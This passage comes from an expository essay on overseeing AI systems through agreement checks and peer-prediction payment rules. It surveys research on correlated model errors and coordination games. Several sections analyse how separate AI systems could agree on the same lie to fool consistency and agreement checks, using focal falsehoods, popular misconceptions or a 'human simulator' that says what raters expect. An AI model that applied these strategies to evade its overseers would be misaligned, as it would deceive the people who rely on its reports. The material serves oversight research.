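The symmetry also limits peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score each report by comparing it with other reports. These rules can be much more sophisticated than a reward for matching, but *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) concludes that, at best, such a rule can pay more for truth than for every alternative except relabellings.

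According to *Carrot and Stick* (2024), a rule can't distinguish relabelled reports from honest ones without outside information about how common each answer should be. If the overseer knows that about 10% of programs have flaws, it can tell that systems reporting flaws in 90% of them are misreporting. This check fails if half the programs have flaws, because swapping every label still produces reports of flaws in half of them. It also misses systems that call 50 flawed programs sound and 50 sound ones flawed, because the total number of reported flaws doesn't change.

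### What breaks the symmetry in practice

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that its own scheme has a relabelled equilibrium, but calls it "exceedingly unlikely" in practice. That is a reasonable judgement, but not a measurement. Three things favour the honest labels, though nobody seems to have measured how strong any of them is.

The ordinary meaning of words is probably the strongest protection against a wholesale swap, in which two systems reverse "flaw" and "no flaw". People used the word "flaw" for flaws long before any overseer offered a reward, so the systems would have to abandon a convention that everyone else follows. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that consistency alone can't make beliefs interpretable. Listeners also have to assume that speakers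 are mostly right, and both have to be responding to the same world. Someone listening to a friend describe a football match, for example, takes the reported goals to be real. Ordinary meaning doesn't protect against an ordinary lie, because a system that falsely says "no flaw" needs the overseer to take those words in their usual sense.

**Prior habits.** When every match earns the same reward, the incentive favours whichever labelling most systems already use, and *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* likewise puts the threshold at 50%. Habit therefore strongly protects the truth when most systems start out honest, but works just as strongly against it on questions where most would start with the same wrong answer.

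A system that swaps labels has to find the true answer and then reverse it. If reversing it takes effort equivalent to a reward of *c*, each system nets 1 − *c* in the swapped equilibrium and 1 in the honest one. A system that switches to honesty alone avoids the effort but loses the whole reward of 1, so the swapped equilibrium survives unless *c* is greater than 1. For yes-or-no answers, *c* is close to zero, so this effort is the weakest protection. It matters more when systems have to keep up a false account through many detailed questions.

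If two systems swap the labels "true" and "false" in all their answers, this is also less dangerous than it looks, because an overseer who discovered the swap could reverse it. Bovens and Hartmann note that a source known to lie every time is very informative, since you can believe the opposite of what it says. Selective lies are harder to undo because the overseer has to find out which answers are false.

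### Consistency within one system and agreement between systems

An overseer can check whether one system's answers could all be true together, or whether different systems give the same answer. Both can be called consistency checks, but they catch different errors.

Checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other can expose some relabellings that checking for matching answers alone cannot. Suppose the first part of a program has a flaw and the second does not. An overseer asks a system whether the first part has a flaw, whether the second does, and whether both do. The honest answers are yes, no and no. A system that reverses every answer says no, yes and yes, which contradicts itself. But a system that reverses only the basic facts and then reasons correctly says no, yes and no, which is consistent but wrong about both parts. Davidson's point applies here too, since logical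 consistency fixes the meaning of words like "and" and "not" but little else.

Philosophers call the general problem the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that is incompatible with it. Olsson observes that a well-written novel may be far more coherent than reality. Agreement between systems helps with this, because two novelists working separately would be very unlikely to write the same novel.

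| What is wrong | Internal consistency | Agreement between systems |
|---|---|---|
| A slip that contradicts the system's other answers | Catches it | Catches it unless the other system makes the same slip |
| A consistent story that one system invented | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| A mistake that both systems share and reason from correctly | Misses it | Misses it |

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because a complete fiction can pass both. If two readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories are asked where Holmes lived, who shared his rooms and what that man did for a living, their answers will be consistent and will match, even if they have never met and don't want to deceive anyone. Books can give separate AI systems a common signal just as well as the world can, and these systems learn from many of the same books.

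## Which false answers can AI systems agree on, and how often do they?

Fiction is not the only kind of falsehood that separate AI systems can agree on without planning. The table shows five others.

| Kind of falsehood | Question | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconception | Does cracking your knuckles give you arthritis? | Yes | There is no good evidence that it does |
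| Accepted but wrong expert view | How many chromosomes does a human cell normally have? (asked in 1950) | 48 | 46 |
| Natural slip in a derivation | A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and back along the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? | 45 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Answer that pleases the questioner | Is my novel ready to send to publishers? | Yes | No, it needs another draft |
| Answer a human rater would give | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Yes, the camera shows it | No, a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera |

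Language models learn popular misconceptions from the text they train on. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about such misconceptions. The best model they tried answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. The questions and answers have now been public for five years, so newer models may have trained on them, and leading developers have largely stopped reporting scores.

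Wrong expert views are harder to spot because the best available references repeat them. From the 1920s, geneticists accepted that humans have 48 chromosomes, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956. A system trained on textbooks from 1950 would probably have said 48, and even a system that had worked out the right number would have expected the others to say 48.

The mistake in the third row is averaging the two speeds. The car spends twice as long at the lower speed, so if the town is 60 km away, the 120 km round trip takes three hours, an average of 40 km/h. People make this mistake independently, and a system that knows the right answer can reproduce the mistake with a plausible derivation.

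The fourth row is the pleasing answer that, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, separated oracles could converge on.

The diamond example comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI system that guards a vault and can predict what its camera will show. The overseer trains a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system knows, and rewards it for answers that human raters mark as correct. This training could produce a reporter that honestly translates the system's knowledge, or a "human simulator" that works out what a human would conclude from the camera and says that. Both get the same score whenever the raters reach the right conclusion, so the overseer can't tell from these scores which one the training has produced.

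A human simulator can also produce the other falsehoods in the table. If the raters believe a misconception, trust a textbook or overlook a slip, it gives the wrong answer they would give. Follow-up questions, such as whether anyone has touched the diamond, normally make an invented lie hard to sustain, but the simulator can answer them using the same model of what the human believes. Two simulators trained on similar raters would have much the same model.

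### Can a system give the same wrong answer twice?

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested a test for lies in a 2025 comment on John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He imagined asking an AI system that might occasionally lie, on a subject of its choice, for a number that would take a human eight hours to work out. He proposed asking for a justification and running the system twice, once on the original question and once on a rephrased or transformed version. He thought it would be very hard for the system to give consistent explanations that led to the same wrong number.

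A critic in the thread replied that a typical lie is more likely to be an argument with a subtle, natural mistake that the system recognises than a random number. The system might also present whatever argument seems most natural to the user, despite knowing that it overlooks major problems. Or it might repeat a wrong answer that most experts believe, because its training rewarded agreement with them. The critic thought such pressures could make consistent wrong answers the default in some situations, and that solving this would take more than asking twice but wouldn't necessarily be very hard.

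Another participant asked whether the critic was claiming that there is almost always a "Schelling" mistake, a natural error that separate runs would both choose, or that false answers would perform better than true ones in important cases, so that deliberate deception hardly mattered. The participant doubted the first claim. "Almost always" matters because an overseer who catches suspicious behaviour even some of the time can investigate it or retrain the system. The participant also proposed looking for places where a natural mistake is available and examining them more closely. A deceptive system would then need mistakes that humans don't find obvious, or ones that survive the closer examination. The critic replied that they meant the second claim.

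The two sides therefore disagreed less than it first seemed. But in Shlegeris's example the system chooses where to lie, so its strategy can work even if many questions have no natural mistake, as long as it recognises the ones that do and answers the rest honestly. Searching in advance for questions with a natural mistake is a good response, but it works only if the overseer can find the same ones as the system.

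Experiments on models that aren't trying to deceive anyone give some support to asking twice. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) tested whether three fairly small models gave the same answer when a question appeared in different forms with the same meaning. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the model's answers agreed more on the first about 86% to 91% of the time. But the method only measures how much the answers vary, so it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

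In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time on average, but only about 9% of the clinical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations. An overseer who required matching reasons would have rejected most of these shared answers, including correct ones. Two runs of one model might give more similar reasons, but in the same study, models whose answers were more consistent tended to give less faithful explanations. A model that keeps repeating an answer may be using the same shortcut each time.

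In the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and you have to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people make the natural mistake of choosing A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had groups of language models discuss this kind of puzzle. On a version with the same logic presented differently, the groups came close to total agreement, and most of that agreement was on wrong answers. On the classic version, hiding the other members' answers barely reduced agreement among models in reasoning mode, so they didn't need discussion to reach it.

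### How often do wrong models choose the same wrong answer?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
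|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate on both leaderboards. Some of the most similar pairs were closely related, such as two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, even though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

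More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

An overseer who uses one model's answers to mark another's can therefore misjudge the second model's accuracy. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. It also understated the accuracy of better models, which lost marks for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

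*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show the overseer which model to believe.

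Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key rather than shared false beliefs. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible cause of the confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared on a science test. That comparison included only 12 shared wrong answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

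Multiple-choice tests can also mislead because models may favour certain answer letters when they are unsure. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference among answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Changing the order of the options is a sensible precaution, but one small model's preference is unlikely to explain the agreement among hundreds of others.

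The leaderboard figures also leave out how often two models fail on the same question. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both fail. If their failures are independent, both fail on 4% of questions, and 3.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both fail on 12%, then 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

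### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

An overseer could try to avoid shared errors by using systems from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested this idea on 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation in correctness between two models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Mixing families therefore helped, but all 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

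Model family made less difference in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. Six leading judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, so the overseer gets a more independent but worse second opinion.

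*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the main judge. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Pairing a hesitant model with a more decisive one worked better. This comparison was small, with two judges, whereas Kim and colleagues found across hundreds of models that those from the same developer do tend to share errors. Overseers should therefore measure how similar two models' errors are rather than infer it from who developed them.

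The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But this affects human forecasters too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

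Newer models may be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers highlighted in 120 web documents. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but it levelled off at about the same level as agreement between two readers. There is no correct sentence to highlight, so these are not shared errors, but they suggest that two current models have more similar ideas about what stands out, which they would need in order to find the same focal point.

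### When does agreement between models track the truth?

Agreement between models can still be very useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used one strong model to generate twelve candidate solutions to each problem, then chose between them based on agreement across several models. On AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems, this method found a correct solution whenever the twelve candidates included one. It also did better than using a single model to check the solutions. Its accuracy was still limited because the models sometimes made the same error.

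*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) gave 34 models 169 radiology questions, first without help and then with a system that looked up relevant material. With this help, agreement rose on 106 questions. The majority was right on 95 of these, but on the other 11, about a tenth, the models had moved closer to agreeing on a wrong answer.

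Question format probably explains much of the difference between the mathematics and Colombian law results. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same one. A multiple-choice law question offers only a few wrong options, and some of them may be very tempting. As in the calculation with two witnesses, agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when errors spread over many answers. But a mistake that is easy to make can lead many solvers to the same wrong number, even when thousands are possible.

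Agreement is especially hard to interpret when the overseer wants a judgement rather than a number. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) asked three models to diagnose what had gone wrong for school students in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with each other, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 with the answers that human experts had settled on. An overseer who saw only the agreement between models might have concluded that they were reliable.

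Asking one model the same question repeatedly can produce misleading agreement simply because the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer will usually be the most common, and more samples make this more likely. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that this effect explained essentially all of the wrong consensus in the open-weight models it tested. More samples help an overseer identify the model's most likely answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

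### From shared mistakes to shared lies

The figures so far concern models that got a question wrong, usually because they didn't know the answer. A liar knows the answer, and its partner may know it too. The error studies give some idea of which false answers are attractive, but they can't show how often two informed liars would choose the same one, because they count only the questions that both models got wrong.

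Suppose that models that know the truth and lie would choose the same false answer as often as mistaken models do. In the earlier example with two oracles, A does better by lying only if B is more than 0.9 times as likely to tell the same lie as to tell the truth. The table shows how likely A must think B is to lie for lying to be A's better choice.

| When B lies, chance that it chooses A's falsehood | A does better by lying if B's chance of lying is above |
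|---|---|
| 33% (random choice among three) | 73% |
| 60% (average on Helm) | 60% |
| 87% (average on Colombian law) | 51% |
| 100% | 47% |

A popular falsehood makes lying considerably easier, but A must still expect B to lie about half the time before lying itself. The error studies don't show that B would lie that often.

But honest mistakes by B count too. In the Wason puzzle, if the overseer rewards agreement, a system that knows the right cards but expects the others to choose A and 4 would do better by also choosing A and 4.

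A direct test would give two models a question that both can answer, reward them for agreeing on anything except the truth, and count how often they match. None of the studies described here did this, and the nearest substitute is coordination games.

In the games that Ballestero and colleagues ran, models matched more often than people did. Pairs of models that agreed more when simply answering also tended to agree more when trying to match, so the similarity behind shared mistakes may also help models coordinate deliberately. Even when the instructions promised a reward for giving different answers, copies of one model matched 27% of the time, different models 9%, and people about 4%.

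*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in matching pennies, a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player will lose to a clever opponent, so in one of the two roles the best strategy is to choose each option half the time. Two copies of a model that followed this strategy separately would make the same choice 50% of the time. With reasoning switched on, copies of most of the models made the same choice at least 83% of the time, although nothing rewarded them for agreeing. Giving the models a randomising tool lowered the rate to about 50% for some of them.

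The option that stands out to a model can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Aharon and colleagues asked models to try to pick the same option as a partner from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People playing the same game mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the researchers recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. An overseer could disrupt a focal falsehood by wording the question differently for each system, though careless wording might create one.

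Models do much worse when nothing makes one option more natural than another. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light before Bob guesses the animal. Together they gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Using the light loses no points, but it works only if both players assume the same code, and "on means cat" is no better than "on means dog".

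Pairs of different leading models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the code was arbitrary but still used the light, with "on" meaning cat. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog and called this the natural convention. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and instead turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. More capable models didn't reliably do better either. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option in the original game, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

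These failures support the claim that invented lies are hard to coordinate. If two systems have to invent a security flaw, the line of code they blame may be as arbitrary as the meaning of the light. A popular misconception or a natural slip is easier to coordinate on because each system can find it without inventing anything.

Hayler and colleagues also improved coordination by giving every model the same short statement of general principles for coordinating with unknown partners. The models then consistently chose the safe option in the game with the light. If developers give separate systems the same guidance of this kind, those systems might also coordinate better on a lie, even if the guidance never mentions lying.

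## Can a payment rule make honesty the best-paid equilibrium?

An overseer has little control over which falsehoods AI systems find obvious, but it controls what they earn. Peer prediction sets those payments to favour honest reports, even though the overseer never learns the true answers. Economists and computer scientists developed it for online reviews and crowdsourcing, where a company may pay thousands of people to label images or mark essays and can't check all their work.

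### Scoring a report as a forecast

Paying people for agreement can make them lie even when everyone else is honest. When an eBay seller has almost perfect reviews, a buyer who has a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If eBay paid her for matching the next buyer's review, she would expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the peer-prediction method as a way round this. It has four steps:

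1. A buyer reports a good or a bad experience.
2. The website uses her report to calculate how likely another buyer, her peer, is to report a good experience.
3. The peer reports.
4. The website pays the first buyer according to how well the forecast from step 2 predicted the peer's report.

Step 4 needs a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that scores a forecast once the outcome is known, and under which forecasters expect their highest score when they state the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. One example is the logarithmic rule,

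R(x, p) = ln p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome x that occurred. These scores are never positive, but the website can add the same amount to all of them without changing anyone's incentives.

In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are high quality and give 85% of buyers a good experience. The other half give only 45% of buyers a good experience. A buyer should therefore put the chance that her peer has a good experience at 71% if her own was good and 54% if it was bad. The website makes the same calculation from her report.

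| Buyer's report | Website's forecast of a good report from the peer | Score if the peer reports "good" | Score if the peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Bad" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A buyer who has had a bad experience and expects her peer to be honest has an expected score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or about −0.69, if she reports "bad". If she reports "good", her expected score falls to about −0.75, because the website then makes a forecast that she knows is too optimistic. Under a plain reward for agreement she would have lied, since "good" has a 54% chance of matching.

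Honesty is a strict equilibrium here, meaning that anyone who changes strategy alone does worse. When the peer is honest, only the honest report makes the website's forecast equal the buyer's own belief, and a strictly proper rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. The proof assumes that good and bad experiences lead to different beliefs about the peer, which they almost always do, and that the website and the buyer start from the same probabilities. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating those probabilities from past ratings.

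But the proof assumes that the peer is honest. If all buyers report "good" whatever their experience, each scores −0.34, and a buyer who switched to "bad" would score −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. These reports give the website no information about the product, yet they pay much better than honest ones, which average about −0.63. "Always bad" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only −0.78. The rule makes honesty an equilibrium, which rewarding plain agreement did not, but buyers still earn the most when they all ignore the product and report "good".

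### What it means to make truth "focal"

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, set out to change which equilibrium pays best. In their setting, each player privately sees either 0 or 1, and seeing one of them makes it more likely that the others saw it too. They proved that the original peer prediction method has between seven and nine equilibria in this setting, and that in some of them players report partly at random. In their example of a restaurant that satisfies 60% of its customers on average, each player earns 0.715 if everyone always reports satisfaction and about 0.52 if everyone is honest.

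The first of two changes to the payment rule is to choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on what the players saw. In one class of cases, players earn nothing if their reports differ, 1 if they agree on the less common answer, and a smaller fixed amount if they agree on the more common one.

That still leaves "always 0" and "always 1", which can pay even more. The second change penalizes a player whenever all the other players give the same report. Players can't avoid the penalty by changing their own reports, so it doesn't affect what they should say, and every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. But players who all give the same answer every time always pay the penalty, while honest players in a large group rarely do.

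With these changes, honesty has a strictly higher expected payoff than every other equilibrium. The result holds only with enough players, because the other players in a small honest group will often agree by chance. It is impossible with two players, but thirty are enough in an example where the probability of seeing a 1 is between 50% and 90%. One answer must also be more common than the other. Otherwise, by the relabelling symmetry, players could swap the two answers and earn just as much.

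Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium "focal" if it has the highest expected payoff. Schelling used the term for an option that players expect each other to choose, which need not pay more than the alternatives. The theorem shows that honesty pays best, but not that players will expect it of each other.

Paying the most for honesty does make an honest equilibrium more likely, because players who understand the payments have a reason to prefer honesty and to expect others to prefer it. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) cite a model of players who learn from experience, in which honesty was significantly more stable under rules that paid it best. They also note that experiments with people have had conflicting results on how much the other equilibria matter in practice.

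### Paying for agreement beyond chance

According to Shnayder and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that when two players answer a single yes-or-no question, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoided this problem by using several questions. Their rule needs neither a forecast nor a large group of players.

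In its simplest version, two AI systems, A and B, both inspect program 1. A also inspects program 2, and B inspects program 3. For each program, they report whether it has a security flaw. A earns 1 if the two answers about program 1 match, and loses 1 if A's answer about program 2 matches B's answer about program 3. On average, then,

payment = chance of matching on the same question − chance of matching on different questions.

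The second term measures how often the systems agree when they judge different programs. If half of all programs have flaws, two honest systems that are each right about 89% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, will match on 80% of shared programs and 50% of different ones, so each earns 0.3 on average. Two systems that always answer "no flaw" match every time on both shared and different programs, so they earn nothing.

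Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, for yes-or-no questions, no equilibrium pays more than the one where everyone makes a full effort and reports honestly. This holds even if players differ in skill or use different strategies for different questions. The only other equilibrium that pays as much is the one where everyone makes a full effort but always reports the opposite answer.

Questions with more than two answers are harder. If one marker gives an essay 4 out of 5, another marker may well give it a 5, and a rule that rewards only exact matches can then favour misreporting. Shnayder and colleagues found this kind of overlap between grades on a large online course platform. Their solution is to reward every pair of answers, i and j, that occur together more often than chance, so that

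P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j) > 0.

Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and answering without looking always pays less. But some strategies that distort the answers may pay as much as honesty.

### The strongest shared signal wins

These guarantees assume that the only thing two systems both observe is the evidence the overseer is asking about, but real programs contain much else that both can see. Suppose half of them include a comment saying "security tested", and the comment is unrelated to whether the program has a flaw. Both systems could answer "no flaw" when they see the comment and "flaw" when they don't. If one of them occasionally overlooks it, their answers might match 95% of the time when they review the same program and 50% of the time when they review different ones.

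| What both systems do | Match on the same program | Match on different programs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Always say "no flaw" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Follow the comment | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |

Following the comment is also an equilibrium, and it pays 50% more than honesty even though the answers contain no information about flaws. If B follows the comment and A alone becomes honest, A matches B half the time on every kind of question and earns nothing. A system that follows the comment while its partner is honest also earns nothing, so neither system has a reason to leave the honest equilibrium on its own. If A expects B either to be honest or to follow the comment, honesty is the better choice for A only if A is more than 60% sure that B will be honest.

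Shnayder and colleagues mention this limitation and credit it to a 2016 paper by Gao and others, which recommends checking some reports against the facts instead. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives the example of markers who can still earn the highest possible payments when they base their grades on the first word of each essay. Such behaviour seems impossible to rule out completely, according to Frongillo and colleagues.

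This problem arises even when both systems are honest. Copies of one model that share most of their mistakes might give matching answers on 95% of programs while being right about only 70% of them. They would earn 0.45 each, compared with 0.30 for the more accurate pair whose mistakes are independent. An overseer who used these payments to choose between models would pick the less accurate ones. Peer prediction rewards whatever signal the systems share most strongly, whether that is the truth, a common error or an irrelevant comment.

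The signal can also be an opinion. Miller and colleagues describe an employee, from the economist Canice Prendergast's work on "yes men", who has a view about a business plan and some idea of what the boss will think of it. If the payment depends on predicting the boss's report, the employee will at least partly say what the boss wants to hear, and no scoring rule can extract only the employee's own view. They suggest asking employees separately for their own view and for what they expect the boss to think, so that they have nothing useful left to hide. AI systems that can predict what a human rater would say are in much the same position.

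Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two people to arrange a lie. This doesn't help against a comment every system can see or a misconception every system has learned, because any peer the overseer chooses will have seen or learned it too.

### When the evidence is finer than the answers

Most of these theorems assume that a system can observe only "flaw" or "no flaw". In practice, a system will be more suspicious of some programs than others and has to decide how much suspicion is enough to report a flaw. Frongillo and colleagues studied what happens when people marking essays form a detailed impression of each but can report only "high" or "low".

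They first considered paying markers simply for agreeing with each other. Suppose markers' impressions follow a bell curve, and each impression reflects both the essay's real quality and the marker's own error. A teacher tells the markers to report "high" for anything slightly better than average. A marker whose impression falls just above this line knows that some of it is probably error, and so expects a second marker's impression to be a little closer to the average and probably below the line. Reporting "low" is therefore more likely to produce agreement. Once the borderline markers do this, the line has in effect moved up, and the markers just above the new line face the same choice. Eventually everyone reports "low" for every essay. If the teacher sets the line below average, they all report "high" instead.

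An equilibrium is stable if players return to it after a small disturbance. With a plain reward for agreement and a bell curve, the two uninformative equilibria are stable. Drawing the line at exactly the average is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because any small error starts a drift away from it.

The rule from Dasgupta and Ghosh reverses this. The uninformative equilibria become unstable, and the markers drift towards drawing the line at the average from almost any starting point. This is an advantage, but the teacher can't choose a different standard, because half the essays will end up on each side. Similarly, an overseer who wanted systems to flag only the worst 10% of programs might get systems that flag half.

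Stability also depends on the evidence. If essays fall into two clearly separate groups and the markers judge them accurately, even a plain reward for agreement has a stable equilibrium in which they draw the line between the groups. This is another reason for an overseer to ask precise questions. When the evidence has no natural gap, Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for more detailed grades and converting them to "high" or "low" afterwards. With four grades, the teacher can choose among only three lines.

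### Peer prediction with language models

Language models rarely give answers as simple as "high" or "low". Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers with the help of an "expert", a language model that may be much weaker than the models it scores. The expert estimates how likely model B was to write its answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. A's score is

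ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, for example, A scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. A well-informed answer can even help the expert predict a wrong one, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller than the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than using the verdicts of a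 judge with 7 billion parameters.

Small experts also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. When a model directly judged answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, it scored worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the other model's answer. A misleading answer therefore harms the weak expert's forecast more and earns a lower score.

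Reliability varied with the models and the subject. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the model tested. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at between 0.75 and 0.82 in mathematics, physics and biology. The correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Popular misconceptions could contribute to the negative correlation, since they can lead models to agree on wrong answers, but the study did not test that explanation.

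The scores also depended on how many of the models were deceptive. In one test, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, with Mistral-7B as the expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when there were two or more of them. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

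Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the group is large and varied. Neither theorem covers models that deceive together. The training experiment didn't test this either, because the researchers scored a fixed set of answers in advance. A model that kept learning from its scores would have more chances to discover a shared cue that earned higher scores than the truth.

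*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule. One model answers questions, and several different models judge whether each answer is correct. The rule pays the judges based on how their verdicts compare with one another, and rewards the first model when its answer fits the majority verdict. The researchers report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods on benchmarks including ARC, MMLU and GPQA, which test school-level to graduate-level knowledge. Models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion. Part of the gain may come from combining several models' judgements.

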